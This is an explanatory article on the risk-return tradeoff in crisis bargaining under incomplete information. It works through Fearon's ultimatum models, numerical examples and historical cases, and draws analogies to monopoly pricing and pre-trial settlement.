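# The risk-return tradeoff when making offers to an opponent of unknown strength

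## Why is there always a deal that both sides prefer to fighting?

The risk-return tradeoff is a concept in bargaining theory. It arises when a party has to make an offer without knowing how strong its opponent is, or how willing to fight. A generous offer makes a fight unlikely but gives more away. A stingy offer keeps more if the opponent accepts it, but the opponent is more likely to refuse. Political scientists developed the idea to explain wars between states, and most of the literature uses their vocabulary, but it applies more generally. Two parties bargaining over a settlement before a trial, for example, are in much the same position. "War" here means any fallback that leaves the two sides together with less than a deal would.

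The tradeoff is based on an older idea, that wars are failures of bargaining. Powell (2006) traces the formal approach back at least to the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed in 1960 that most "conflict situations are essentially bargaining situations". Most later work builds on the political scientist James Fearon's version. According to Lake and Wan's *Paradigm Shift* (2025), international relations scholars who had pictured states as seeking victory then came to see war as leaving everyone worse off than the agreements they might have reached. Widely used textbooks now teach the newer view.

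*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war destroys lives and resources, and both sides know this before it begins. Whatever division of territory or power the fighting produces, they could have agreed to it beforehand and avoided the losses. Historians often explain a war by showing that the leaders judged the gamble worthwhile. Fearon replies that this leaves the main thing unexplained, because both sides would have preferred the same outcome without the losses. An explanation has to show first that such a deal exists, and then what stopped the two sides from finding it.

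### War as a costly lottery

Two sides contest a prize of size 1, such as a territory or a sum of money. One side, the proposer, demands a share x and offers the remaining 1 - x to the other, the responder. If they don't agree, they fight, and the winner takes the whole prize.

If the sides fight, the proposer wins 1 with probability p and nothing otherwise. It pays a war cost of a either way, so its expected payoff is p - a. The responder wins with probability 1 - p and pays c, so its expected payoff is 1 - p - c. These payoffs are the sides' reservation values, the smallest shares they will accept instead of fighting.

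The proposer does better from a deal than from war whenever x is greater than p - a. The responder, who keeps 1 - x, does better whenever 1 - x is greater than 1 - p - c, or equivalently, whenever x is less than p + c. Both sides therefore prefer any demand between p - a and p + c to war. Theorists call this interval the bargaining range. Its width is a + c, the amount that a war would destroy, and it is never empty because both costs are positive. For example, the deal x = p is always inside the range. It gives each side a share equal to its chance of winning, which is what each would win on average by fighting, without either side bearing the costs of war.

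In Fearon's own example, two people can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it, or they can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance at the full $100. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 - $20 = $30 to each, so neither should settle for less. Any split that gives each person at least $31 leaves both better off than fighting. Avoiding war saves them $40 in total, and they bargain over how to divide that $40.

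A stronger side can expect better terms, but it has no more reason to fight than a weaker one. Changing the odds of winning shifts the range of acceptable demands without narrowing it. If the proposer's chance of winning rises to 80 percent, it expects $60 from war and the responder expects nothing, so the acceptable demands now run from $60 to $100, which is still a $40 range.

The costs a and c are measured relative to the value of the prize, so, as Fearon points out, they reflect how much a side values winning as well as the damage it expects to suffer. Suppose a war would cost the responder $1 billion. If the territory at stake is worth $100 billion to it, c is 0.01; if the territory is worth $2 billion, c is 0.5. A low c can therefore mean that the responder expects little damage from fighting or that it cares a great deal about the prize. In this report, a "resolved" responder is one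 with a low c.

### What the result depends on

Fearon lists three assumptions, and each of them does real work.

The prize must be divisible. If the $100 were a single object that only one person could own, whoever went without it would get nothing and would rather fight for an expected $30. Fearon doubts that many disputes are like this, since money can usually make up the difference. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 238 BC Carthage avoided a war with Rome by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents (Baliga and Sjöström 2024, *Causes of War*). Rivals can also take turns or draw lots. Mafia families apparently allocated construction contracts by lottery to avoid fighting over them. But nobody seems to have proposed before the Franco-Prussian War that two candidates for the Spanish throne reign in alternate years, and Fearon attributes failures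 of this kind mostly to domestic politics and custom. Baliga and Sjöström give somewhat more room to the view that indivisibility can prevent a deal. They cite work on sacred sites, pride and ideology, where no middle ground may exist, and Powell's point that the loser of a coin toss may refuse to honour it.

The argument assumes that neither side likes risk, meaning that each values a certain half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Risk aversion widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, and if both sides are risk-averse, such deals exist even when war costs nothing. If the sides like risk, there can be no such deal. For example, suppose the whole prize is worth 1 and each side values a share s at s squared, so that half the prize is worth only a quarter of the whole. With even odds and a cost of 0.2, war is worth 0.3 to each side, so neither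 will accept less than about 55 percent of the prize. Together they want about 110 percent, which no division can provide. Fearon finds such a liking for risk implausible as a general account of leaders, who usually want to keep their territory and power, though he allows that Hitler may have been an exception.

There must also be one true probability of victory, and both sides must know that there is one. If each person in the $100 example were certain of winning, each would expect $80 from war and no split could satisfy both. Disagreement rules out a deal only if the two estimates of victory total more than 100 percent plus the combined costs of war as a share of the prize. In the example that threshold is 140 percent, so two equally confident people would each have to put their chances above 70 percent. Fearon argues that rational opponents cannot simply keep disagreeing in this way, because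 the two estimates cannot both be right and the other side's confidence is evidence. He relies on the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event should reach the same belief about it. On that view, different estimates must come from different information.

This assumption is the most open to doubt. Military analysts with the same facts reach different conclusions. Fearon accepts this, but he classes it as bounded rationality (the limits on anyone's ability to reason through a complex problem) and leaves it out of the model. He even suggests that bounded rationality may matter more than secrets when states disagree about their relative power. His argument describes how fully rational sides behave, which serves as a baseline for judging other behaviour.

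The argument also assumes that the leaders who choose war bear its costs and that both sides can trust a deal to hold. Fearon treats a lack of such trust as a separate cause of war, because a side that expects to grow stronger may be unable to promise credibly that it won't reopen the bargain later. The models in this report mostly set that problem aside and assume that deals hold.

The argument does not require treating war as a lottery. Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, assume only that the two sides' values for war add up to less than 1. This leaves something over to share, whether the war would end in conquest, stalemate or a compromise peace.

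### An ultimatum with nothing hidden

Both sides prefer a range of deals to fighting, and the model needs bargaining rules to predict which one they will reach. The simplest is the ultimatum, in which the proposer makes one demand and the responder either accepts it or fights.

Suppose both sides know p, a and c. We can solve the game by starting with the responder's choice. The responder can get 1 - p - c by fighting, so it accepts any demand that leaves it at least that much. The proposer can work this out in advance. Demanding less than p + c would give away part of the prize, and demanding more would lead to a war worth only p - a to the proposer. It therefore demands exactly x = p + c, the responder accepts, and there is no war. (If p + c is more than 1, the proposer demands the entire prize and gets it.) In the $100 example, the proposer takes $70 and leaves $30.

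At that demand the responder is indifferent between accepting and fighting, but it must accept for the proposer to have a best demand. If the responder refused whenever it was indifferent, the proposer would want to ask for a cent less, but half a cent less would be better still, and so on without end. Acceptance is therefore the only response that makes each side's plan the best reply to the other's, and Baliga and Sjöström give it as the unique solution of the game.

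The proposer collects the whole saving from peace, a + c, and the responder gets no more than it expected from war. The proposer has all the bargaining power and knows the exact minimum the responder will accept, so it can demand this much without risking war.

### Types: an opponent whose limit is hidden

If only the responder knows its own chances and costs, the proposer has to consider a set of possible responders, which game theorists call types. In the simplest case there are two, a soft type that expects little from war and a tough type that expects more. The proposer believes it faces the soft type with probability q.

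A responder can be tough because it has resolve, meaning a low c. Joseph of Austria misjudged resolve in January 1778, when he sent troops into Bavaria believing that Frederick of Prussia, who was old and had gout, would not fight him over it. The result was the War of the Bavarian Succession, which Baliga and Sjöström describe by quoting the historian Geoffrey Blainey. A responder can also be tough because it has strength, meaning a high chance of winning. Fearon recounts that before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought their army could almost certainly beat Japan's. The Japanese chief of staff, who knew far more about both forces, put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once.

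The difference matters to the proposer because the two kinds of toughness affect its own prospects differently. Suppose that in the $100 example its cost of war is always $20, and compare three responders it might meet:

| Responder | Chance of winning | Cost of war | Responder's value for war | Proposer's value for war | Highest demand the responder accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 50% | $20 | $30 | $30 | $70 |
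| Tough through resolve | 50% | $5 | $45 | $30 | $55 |
| Tough through strength | 75% | $20 | $55 | $5 | $45 |

A resolved responder insists on more, but fighting it is no worse for the proposer than fighting a soft one. A strong responder also insists on more, and the proposer expects to lose to it more often. Fey and Kenkel call the first case independent values and the second case interdependent values.

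Hidden types also change what counts as a solution to the game. Fearon and most later theorists use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires each side to do the best it can at every point given its beliefs about the other, and to update those beliefs from observed behaviour by the rules of probability wherever they apply. Suppose the proposer initially thinks soft and tough types equally likely, and makes a demand that every tough type and half of the soft types would refuse. A refusal then has a two-thirds chance of coming from a tough type, so the proposer must lower q, the estimated probability that the opponent is soft, from one half to one third. If both types were certain to refuse, the proposer would learn nothing from a refusal. The rules of probability don't determine what to believe after a move that neither type was supposed to make, so the theorist has to choose a belief and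 defend it.

Most of this machinery is unnecessary in an ultimatum. The responder knows its own type, so it compares the offer with its reservation value. The proposer moves before observing anything, so it relies only on q.

Suppose the proposer knows that the odds are even but not whether war would cost the responder $20 or $5. A demand of $55 would satisfy both types, and the proposer would get $55 instead of the $30 it expects from a war with either. A deal that beats fighting therefore still exists, even though the proposer doesn't know which type it faces. The remaining puzzle is why a rational proposer would ever demand $70, knowing that the tough type, whose war cost is $5, would refuse and fight.

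## Why would a rational proposer accept a chance of war?

A rational proposer will demand $70 instead of the safe $55 if it thinks the responder is likely enough to be soft. A soft responder accepts the higher demand, which gives the proposer $15 more. A tough responder refuses, and the proposer expects only $30 from war, $25 less than the safe demand would have brought. The possible gain and loss balance when the chance of a soft responder is 25/40, or 62.5 percent. Above that, demanding $70 is better on average, even though it sometimes leads to a war that both sides could have avoided.

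### The rule for two types

The same reasoning works for any pair of types. Let D be the gap between their reservation values, which is how much more the proposer can demand from the soft type than from the tough type. Let L be the surplus that a war with the tough type would destroy, which is the sum of both sides' costs in that war.

The safe demand, x, is the most that the tough type will accept, so against that type the proposer keeps the whole saving from peace, L. If the two fight instead, the proposer expects only x - L.

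The risky demand is x + D. The soft type accepts it, with probability q, and the tough type fights, with probability 1 - q. On average the proposer gets

q(x + D) + (1 - q)(x - L) = x + qD - (1 - q)L.

This is more than x when qD is greater than (1 - q)L, or equivalently when

q > L / (L + D).

The proposer only needs to consider demanding x or x + D. Asking for less than x gives up part of the prize without reducing the risk of war. A demand between x and x + D carries the same risk as x + D and gains less when the responder accepts. A demand above x + D means war with both types, and the proposer would rather settle with the soft type at x + D than fight it.

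If war with the tough type would destroy twice as much as the proposer stands to gain from the soft type, risking war is worthwhile only if the soft type is more than twice as likely as the tough one. This assumes that the proposer cares only about its average payoff. A proposer that disliked risk would want better odds.

Fearon worked out the take-it-or-leave-it model of this choice in his 1992 dissertation and published it in the 1995 article. Other political scientists, including James Morrow in 1989, had already built models in which hidden information leads to war. In Fearon's version, one state seizes as much disputed territory as it likes, and the other either accepts the loss or goes to war to reverse it. "The larger the grab, the greater the risk of war", he writes, but the better off the first state is if the second gives in. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of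 Power*, describes the same tradeoff for a state that is content with the existing division of territory and must decide how much to offer a discontented one. Leventoğlu and Tarar, in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?* (2008), credit the name "risk-return tradeoff" to Powell's *In the Shadow of Power* (1999).

### When the responder's resolve is unknown

Suppose the odds of winning are even (p = 0.5) and war lowers the payoff by 0.1 for the proposer, 0.1 for a tough responder and 0.4 for a soft one. The tough type expects 0.4 from war, so the safe demand is 0.6. The soft type expects 0.1, so the risky demand is 0.9.

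The gap D is 0.3. A war with the tough type destroys 0.1 on each side, so L is 0.2. The threshold is 0.2/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.4, so the proposer should take the risk if it believes the chance of a soft responder is above 40 percent.

If the two types are equally likely, the risky demand earns the proposer 0.9 half the time and leads to a war worth 0.4 the other half. It averages 0.65, compared with 0.6 for the safe demand. The proposer therefore accepts a 50 percent chance of war for an average gain of 0.05.

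The risky demand leaves the two sides together worse off than the safe one. It cuts the soft type's share from 0.4 to 0.1, while the tough type expects 0.4 either way. Averaged over both types, the responder loses 0.15 and the proposer gains 0.05. Fighting destroys the other 0.10 on average. The proposer's gain comes entirely out of the soft type's share, and the proposer has no reason to care that the total shrinks.

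In this example the two sides agree completely about who would win. Fearon uses the model to show that war doesn't require disagreement about relative strength. The sides only have to miss the bargaining range, which can happen because one of them doesn't know how much the other minds fighting. Blainey, by contrast, argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, and that they are very unlikely to fight if they agree. Powell makes the same point as Fearon about his own model, but allows that uncertainty about power may still be an important cause of war.

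### When the responder's strength is unknown

Suppose war costs each side 0.1, and both sides know this. The proposer would win with probability 0.7 against a weak responder but only 0.4 against a strong one. The weak responder expects 0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2 from war, so it will accept demands up to 0.8. The strong one expects 0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5, so it will accept demands only up to 0.5.

A proposer might be expected to take more care here, because the opponent that refuses is also the one likely to beat it. But the threshold is exactly the same as before:

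| | Unknown resolve | Unknown strength |
|---|---|---|
| Safe demand | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Risky demand | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Proposer's payoff from war with the tough type | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Gap between reservation values (D) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Surplus destroyed by that war (L) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Threshold for taking the risk | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average payoff of the risky demand at q = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

A strong opponent makes war and the safe deal worse for the proposer by the same amount. The safe demand is p + c and war is worth p - a, where p is the chance of beating the strong type, so the difference is a + c for any p. The possibility of facing a strong opponent therefore lowers the proposer's payoff without making it more cautious.

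This holds only if the proposer correctly infers the opponent's type from a refusal. If both types are equally likely, the proposer's overall chance of winning a war is 55 percent. But the weak type accepts the risky demand, so a refusal leads to war with the strong type, which the proposer has a 40 percent chance of winning. A proposer that used its overall odds to value a refused offer would overestimate its expected payoff from war. It would start making the risky demand when it thought the opponent was about 28 percent likely to be weak, instead of waiting until that probability reached 40 percent.

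Leaders may not reason this way. Fearon argues that if hidden strength were often important, diplomatic records should show leaders concluding from an opponent's stubbornness that they were less likely to win than they had thought. He knew of no clear instance in any international crisis, whereas leaders very commonly revised their views of an opponent's willingness to fight. This was his reading of the record in 1995, not a systematic count, but it suggests that unknown resolve describes many actual crises better than unknown strength does. The logic of the tradeoff applies to both. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains it for a state that is unsure how effective its opponent's forces are and so can estimate its chances in a war only within some range.

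### Many possible opponents

An opponent's cost of war could usually take many values, though assuming only two types makes the arithmetic easy. Claim 2 in the appendix to Fearon's article covers this general case. The proposer knows p but not the responder's cost of war, c, which can be any amount from zero upward. H(c) is the probability that the responder's cost is below c, and h(c) is the density, which measures how concentrated the possible costs are around c.

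The responder accepts demands up to p + c, so it fights when c is less than x - p. A demand of x therefore leads to war with probability H(x - p), and the proposer's average payoff is

H(x - p)(p - a) + [1 - H(x - p)]x.

Raising the demand slightly has two effects. The proposer collects a little more from every responder that still accepts, and the probability of meeting one is 1 - H(x - p). It also pushes into war those responders that were only just willing to accept. Each of these turns a payoff of x into a payoff of p - a, a loss of x - p + a. At the best demand the gain and the loss are equal, which gives Fearon's condition:

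h(x - p) / [1 - H(x - p)] = 1 / (x - p + a).

Statisticians call the left-hand side a hazard rate. For a machine, it measures how likely one that is still running is to fail in the next moment. Here, as the proposer's demand rises gradually from p, it measures how likely a responder that would have accepted every demand so far is to refuse the next small increase. The right-hand side is smaller the more the proposer would lose from a refusal. The proposer should keep raising its demand as long as the hazard rate is below the right-hand side, and stop when the two are equal.

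To ensure that this condition picks out a single best demand, Fearon assumes that the hazard rate never falls as c rises. The right-hand side always falls as the demand rises, so the two sides can be equal at only one demand. He notes that a broad range of distributions satisfy the assumption. The two-type case doesn't, because the risk of refusal jumps at the tough type's limit, stays flat, and then jumps again at the soft type's limit. The proposer therefore has to compare two separate demands and can't just keep raising the demand until the gains run out.

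There are three possible results. If h(0) is greater than 1/a, even a small increase above p isn't worth the risk, so the proposer demands exactly p. Even a responder with no war costs would accept that, so there is no risk of war. If the hazard rate is still below the right-hand side of the condition when the demand reaches 1, the proposer demands the whole prize. Otherwise, the best demand is between p and 1, where the two sides of the condition are equal.

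Only the first of these avoids war for certain, and it can't occur if the proposer's cost of war, a, is low enough, because 1/a then exceeds any given h(0). So a proposer with a low enough cost of war always takes some risk. Nearly every responder accepts a demand slightly higher than the safe demand, p. The few that refuse have almost no war costs, so fighting them destroys little more than a. If a is tiny, the proposer risks very little to improve its terms with almost everyone.

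That argument holds only if the responder's cost of war might be close to zero. If the proposer knew that this cost was between 0.2 and 0.3, with every value equally likely, a war would destroy at least 0.2 even if it cost the proposer nothing. The chance to gain at most another 0.1 wouldn't justify that risk, so the safe demand would be best.

### An example with a range of costs

Let p be 0.5 and a be 0.1 again, and let the responder's cost be uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.4. The hazard rate at a demand of x is 1/(0.9 - x), because 0.9 is the most that any responder would accept. The right-hand side of Fearon's condition is 1/(x - 0.4), which equals the hazard rate when x is 0.65.

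| Demand | Chance of war | Proposer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0.500 |
| 0.55 | 12.5% | 0.531 |
| 0.60 | 25% | 0.550 |
| 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.556 |
| 0.70 | 50% | 0.550 |
| 0.80 | 75% | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 100% | 0.400 |

The best demand carries a 37.5 percent chance of war and earns 0.556 on average, compared with 0.5 for the safe demand. Even a small increase from the safe demand, from 0.50 to 0.51, benefits the proposer on average. The chance of war rises by only 2.5 percentage points, and a war would leave the proposer 0.1 worse off than the safe deal. In the other 97.5 percent of cases it gains 0.01, so its average payoff rises by about 0.007.

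The proposer's average payoff is nearly flat around its maximum. A proposer that asked for 0.60 instead of 0.65 would give up less than 0.01 on average and cut the chance of war by a third. One that asked for 0.70 would lose the same amount on average and face war half the time. A slight misjudgement, or a slight distaste for war not counted in the cost a, would therefore change the chance of war a great deal while barely affecting the proposer's payoff. This makes it much safer to predict that a proposer like this one will run some risk than to predict how much.

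With the same spread of costs, the proposer would make an offer that carried no risk of war if its own cost were 0.4 or more. If its cost stayed at 0.1 but its chance of winning were 0.9, it would demand the whole prize and accept a 25 percent chance of war.

### A gamble that can go wrong

In the model, the kind of war that historians often explain by saying one side misjudged the other doesn't have to involve any error. Fearon's examples of such misjudgments include North Korea misjudging American willingness to defend South Korea, and the United States then misjudging Chinese willingness to defend North Korea. In a hundred disputes like the two-type example with unknown resolve, where half of the responders are soft, a proposer that always made the safe demand would collect 60 in total. One that always made the risky demand would average 65 and fight about fifty wars. It would know that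 about half its offers would fail, and it would still be right to make each one given what it knew at the time. Leventoğlu and Tarar call such an offer an optimal gamble.

A proposer would be mistaken, rather than unlucky, if it believed that 80 percent of responders were soft when only 30 percent were. An observer can't tell which happened from the outbreak of war alone, because good bets and bad ones both sometimes lose. The observer also has to know what the leaders thought the odds were when they acted. On Fearon's account, German leaders in July 1914 accepted a very serious risk that Russia would fight for Serbia, though they seem to have hoped at first that it would accept Austria's demands. That is closer to a gamble than to a simple failure to foresee that Russia might resist. The gamble may still have been a bad one, and fear of Russia's growing power also made German leaders more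 willing to take it.

Both sides can still regret how a sensible gamble turns out. In the example with unknown resolve, when a tough responder refuses the demand of 0.9, each side expects 0.4 from the war. An equal split would have given each of them 0.5, so both wish the proposer had asked for less.

The proposer learns from the refusal that it is facing the tough type. It would then gladly settle for 0.55, and the responder would agree, but an ultimatum allows no second offer. This raises the questions of whether the risk survives when the two sides can keep talking, and why the responder didn't say beforehand that it was tough. Fearon insists that hidden information explains a war only if something also prevents the sides from sharing it.

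Powell raises a different objection, that these models give a strange account of 1939. In them, the proposer would always prefer to satisfy its opponent if it knew what that would take, however large the concession. War happens only because the proposer doesn't know and offers too little. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims during the 1930s, and Britain and France made growing concessions that they hoped would satisfy him. But on Powell's reading, Britain went to war after becoming more confident about what Hitler wanted and deciding not to grant it. The British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote shortly before the war that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

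Powell accepts that uncertainty on Germany's side fits the events of 1939 reasonably well, since Britain had backed down over Czechoslovakia and might have been expected to do so again over Poland. But he finds it much harder to reconcile with Germany's plans for an all-out air offensive and invasion in the summer of 1940. His objection doesn't change the arithmetic of the tradeoff, but it limits the wars that the tradeoff can explain. Some opponents fight because each knows what the other wants and at least one of them won't accept it, and the models in this section don't cover such wars.

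### The same problem in prices and lawsuits

A monopolist setting a price faces the same choice as the proposer. A low price sells to every customer, while a higher one earns more on each sale but loses the customers who won't pay it. If the seller knew how much each customer would pay, it could charge each one a different price and never lose a worthwhile sale. Because it doesn't know, it often sets a price that turns some customers away.

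The parallel with unknown resolve is exact. We can rewrite the proposer's average payoff as

(p - a) + [1 - H(x - p)] × [x - (p - a)].

The proposer is in effect selling peace at a price x, and a responder will pay at most p + c. By selling, the proposer gives up a war worth p - a to it, so p - a is equivalent to a seller's production cost. The second term is then the probability of a sale multiplied by the profit on it, which is what a monopolist maximises. In the example with a range of costs, the seller's cost is 0.4 and customers will pay between 0.5 and 0.9. The best price is 0.65, halfway between the seller's cost and the most that any customer would pay. Customers who would pay less than 0.65 go without, although each of them values the good at more than it costs to supply. Economists call the value lost in this way deadweight loss, which in bargaining under threat of war is the damage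 done by the fighting.

An opponent's unknown strength slightly complicates the comparison between a proposer and a seller. By making peace, the proposer gives up what it could expect from war, which depends on the opponent's strength. It is as if the seller's cost varied from customer to customer and the seller couldn't observe it.

Economists who study law had reached a similar result before Fearon. Early studies attributed trials to the parties' different expectations about the verdict. Fearon notes that later studies traced those expectations to private information about the strength of the case, and he describes his own analysis as an exact parallel. In *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information*, Bebchuk (1984) modelled how this imbalance of information can prevent a settlement, and how the likelihood and size of a settlement depend on the amount at stake, the cost of litigation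 and what the parties know.

In models of this kind, one party typically knows how strong the case is and the other makes a single offer. The figures for unknown strength apply directly to a lawsuit. Suppose a plaintiff is suing for $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $10,000. The defendant knows whether its defence is weak, in which case the plaintiff wins with probability 0.7, or strong, in which case the plaintiff wins with probability 0.4. Including its legal costs, a defendant with a weak defence expects to lose $80,000 at trial, so it will pay up to that much to settle. One with a strong defence will pay up to $50,000. The plaintiff should demand $80,000 if it thinks a weak defence is more than 40 percent likely, even though a defendant with a strong defence will then go to court.

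Only defendants with strong defences go to court. If half of all defences are weak and every plaintiff demands $80,000, plaintiffs win 40 percent of trials, but they would win 55 percent if every dispute went to court. Someone looking only at the trials would conclude that plaintiffs were bringing weak cases and asking too much. Court records leave out the demands that defendants accepted, just as a list of wars leaves out successful threats.

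Unknown resolve also arises in legal disputes. Powell (1996), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, considers litigants who agree on what a court would probably award but don't know each other's legal costs. The defendant makes an offer, and a plaintiff whose legal costs are low enough rejects it and sues. Powell points out that many other bargainers can force an outcome at some loss to themselves. A party in a coalition government can withdraw and bring about new elections, and in some American states an interest group that can't get its proposal through the legislature can put it directly to the voters.

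## What makes the best offer more or less dangerous?

A proposer takes less risk when war would cost it more. In the example where the responder's cost of war could be anything from 0 to 0.4, war cost the proposer 0.1 and its best demand carried a 37.5 percent chance of war. That chance falls to 25 percent if war costs the proposer 0.2 and to 12.5 percent if it costs 0.3. At 0.4, the proposer makes the safe demand. Even if war cost the proposer nothing, it would accept no more than a 50 percent chance of war, because responders with high costs will concede a lot to avoid war.

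The responder's cost matters too, but only through the proposer's beliefs about it. Suppose the proposer thinks this cost is equally likely to be anything between m - s and m + s, so that m is the average and s measures how unsure the proposer is. If any risk is worth taking, Fearon's condition gives a best demand of p + (m + s - a)/2, and the chance of war is

3/4 - (m + a)/(4s).

On average, a war would destroy m + a. If s is no more than a third of that sum, the formula gives zero or less, and the proposer makes an offer that every type accepts. With m = 0.2 and a = 0.1, the risk of war is zero when s is 0.1, 25 percent when s is 0.15 and 37.5 percent when s is 0.2. A proposer can therefore be quite uncertain about the responder's cost without any risk of war. When s is 0.1, for example, it can't tell a responder with a cost of 0.1 from one with a cost of 0.3, but it still prefers an offer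 that both would accept.

Raising the cost of war lowers the risk only if the added cost is fairly predictable. Suppose s is 0.15 and the two sides begin to trade. A war would now interrupt that trade, which adds 0.05 to the proposer's cost and, on average, 0.05 to the responder's. If the proposer knows exactly how much the responder values the trade, the risk falls from 25 percent to about 8 percent. But if it has little idea, so s rises to 0.25, the risk rises to 35 percent.

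### Higher stakes

Since a and c are costs relative to the value of the prize, a more valuable prize makes them smaller. Whether that makes war more likely depends on who values the prize more. In the 37.5 percent example, if the prize is worth $100 million to each side, a war would cost the proposer $10 million and the responder anything up to $40 million.

If the prize becomes worth $200 million to the proposer alone, the proposer's relative cost halves and the risk rises to about 44 percent. If it becomes worth $200 million to the responder alone, the risk falls to 25 percent. The responder's relative cost then lies between 0 and 0.2, so its possible limits are closer together and the proposer has less to gain by gambling that the responder will accept a poor offer. If the prize doubles in value to both, the two effects cancel and the risk stays at 37.5 percent.

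Malone and Spaniel (2021) find in *High Valuations, Uncertainty, and War* that higher valuations can make war less likely when a state is unsure of its opponent's material costs of fighting. The result depends on the uncertainty being about those costs. If the proposer knew what a war would cost in dollars but not how much the responder valued the prize, higher stakes wouldn't narrow the range of possible opponents in the same way.

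### More uncertainty can mean less war

Widening the range of possible costs raised the risk of war in the examples above, but with two types of responder, greater uncertainty can lower it. In the example with unknown resolve, the proposer makes the risky demand when the chance of a soft responder is above 40 percent. At 39 percent it plays safe and there is no war. At 41 percent it makes the risky demand, and war follows whenever the responder is tough, which is 59 percent of the time. At 50 percent the proposer is most uncertain about which type it faces, but the chance of war has dropped to 50 percent.

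The risk is highest when the proposer's estimate of the probability that the responder is soft is just past the threshold. The proposer is then barely willing to gamble, and the gamble usually fails. Intelligence that raises the estimate from 39 to 41 percent takes the risk from zero to its maximum. Further evidence that the responder is soft then reduces the risk.

The threshold also means that a reputation for toughness can keep the peace. Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, points out that threats are more likely to succeed against a target with a reputation for resolve, because the side making the threat asks for less. So giving in to a threat doesn't show that the target was weak. If even a tough target would have accepted the demand, the side making the threat learns nothing about the target's type when it gives in.

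### When each side knows its own stakes better

So far the responder has known its own costs perfectly. Governments may be unsure what a victory would be worth to them, and an ultimatum can be more dangerous when the responder knows itself better. Suppose the responder knows only that its cost is somewhere between 0 and 0.4. If it is risk-neutral, it acts on the average, 0.2. The proposer knows this and demands p + 0.2, which the responder accepts. If the responder then learns its true cost but the proposer does not, the proposer could be facing any cost in that range, and it chooses a demand with a 37.5 percent chance of war.

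Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, reach the opposite conclusion for a different kind of conflict. In their model, two sides hold out against each other, without making offers, while the danger of a disaster grows, and each decides how long to wait before conceding. The first to concede gets a payoff of 1, and the other gets 1 plus whatever winning is worth to it. If disaster comes first, both get nothing. Neither side knows how much the other stands to gain, and each has only an estimate of its own gain.

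When the two sides start out alike and their gains are independent, more accurate estimates on both sides make it more likely that someone concedes in time. Suppose each side's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. In the equilibrium that Sorokin and Winter study, the conflict then ends peacefully about 84 percent of the time. If better information widens the range to between 0 and 1, with the same average, that figure rises to 87 percent. Better information leads sides that discover they have little to gain to concede early, and those that discover they have a lot to gain to hold out longer. The early concessions matter more because one side's concession is enough to end the conflict.

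Higher stakes make the best offer more dangerous. If every estimate in the second case rose by 0.5, the chance of a peaceful end would fall to about 73 percent.

In Sorokin and Winter's model, a small improvement in only one side's information still helps if the two sides start out alike, though about half as much as the same improvement on both sides. If they start out unequal, it can make disaster more likely. Both this model and the ultimatum involve hidden resolve, so the effect of information depends on what the two sides can do with it. The proposer of an ultimatum can exploit differences in how much responders would concede, but in a contest of endurance neither side makes an offer.

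### Does a stronger proposer fight more often?

The formula for the chance of war doesn't include p, the proposer's chance of winning. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in the 37.5 percent example, the proposer expects 0.1 more from war and every type of responder expects 0.1 less, so the best demand rises from 0.65 to 0.75 and the chance of war stays the same. This is what Lake and Wan mean when they write that in bargaining theory power affects who gains more from a settlement, but not the probability of war.

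The cancellation is exact only under certain assumptions. One is that the proposer isn't already demanding the whole prize, because if it were, it couldn't ask for more as it grew stronger. Another is that an extra share of the prize is worth as much to a side that has little as to one that has a lot.

Suppose instead that both sides are risk-averse and value a share of the prize at its square root. War reduces the proposer's payoff by 0.1 and the responder's by anything from 0 to 1. A proposer with a 20 percent chance of winning demands about 0.60 of the prize and runs a 17 percent risk of war. If its chance of winning rises to 40 percent, it demands about 0.73, but the risk falls to 8 percent. The weaker proposer can safely demand only a small share, so it values any increase highly, and the responder has so much that it barely minds giving up a little more. The weaker proposer therefore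 accepts a higher risk of war to get a larger share. A stronger proposer gains less from each increase, and the responder resists it more. Arming the weaker side can therefore make war less likely, even though that side then demands more.

Power can also affect the costs of war. Sechser assumes that a stronger state suffers less in a war and inflicts more, and that the harm to tough and soft targets grows by the same proportion. Both changes make the stronger state more willing to risk war. Suppose that in the two-type example a military build-up halves the proposer's cost to 0.05 and raises the responder's possible costs by a quarter, from 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.125 and 0.5. The proposer now risks war when it thinks a soft responder is more than 32 percent likely, instead of 40 percent. Averaged over all the proposer's possible beliefs, which Sechser treats as equally likely, the share of demands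 that end in war rises from 18 percent to 23 percent.

This conclusion depends on how the extra harm is distributed. Multiplying both types' costs by the same factor widens the gap between them, so the proposer has more to gain from betting on the soft type. If the build-up instead added 0.1 to each type's cost and left the proposer's own cost unchanged, the gap would stay the same but war with the tough type would be more destructive. The threshold would rise to 50 percent, and the stronger proposer would be more cautious. Sechser shows that his result holds under some other assumptions about costs, but not all.

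His main historical case is the Soviet Union's dealings with Finland in 1939. Stalin demanded a naval base, islands and a new border to protect Leningrad. He had several chances to accept Finnish counteroffers but conceded little, because he didn't believe the Finns would dare to resist. The war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, although Finland lost more territory than Stalin had originally demanded. The case fits the idea that strength encourages large demands, but it isn't a clear example of a sensible gamble because Stalin also badly underestimated how hard the war would be.

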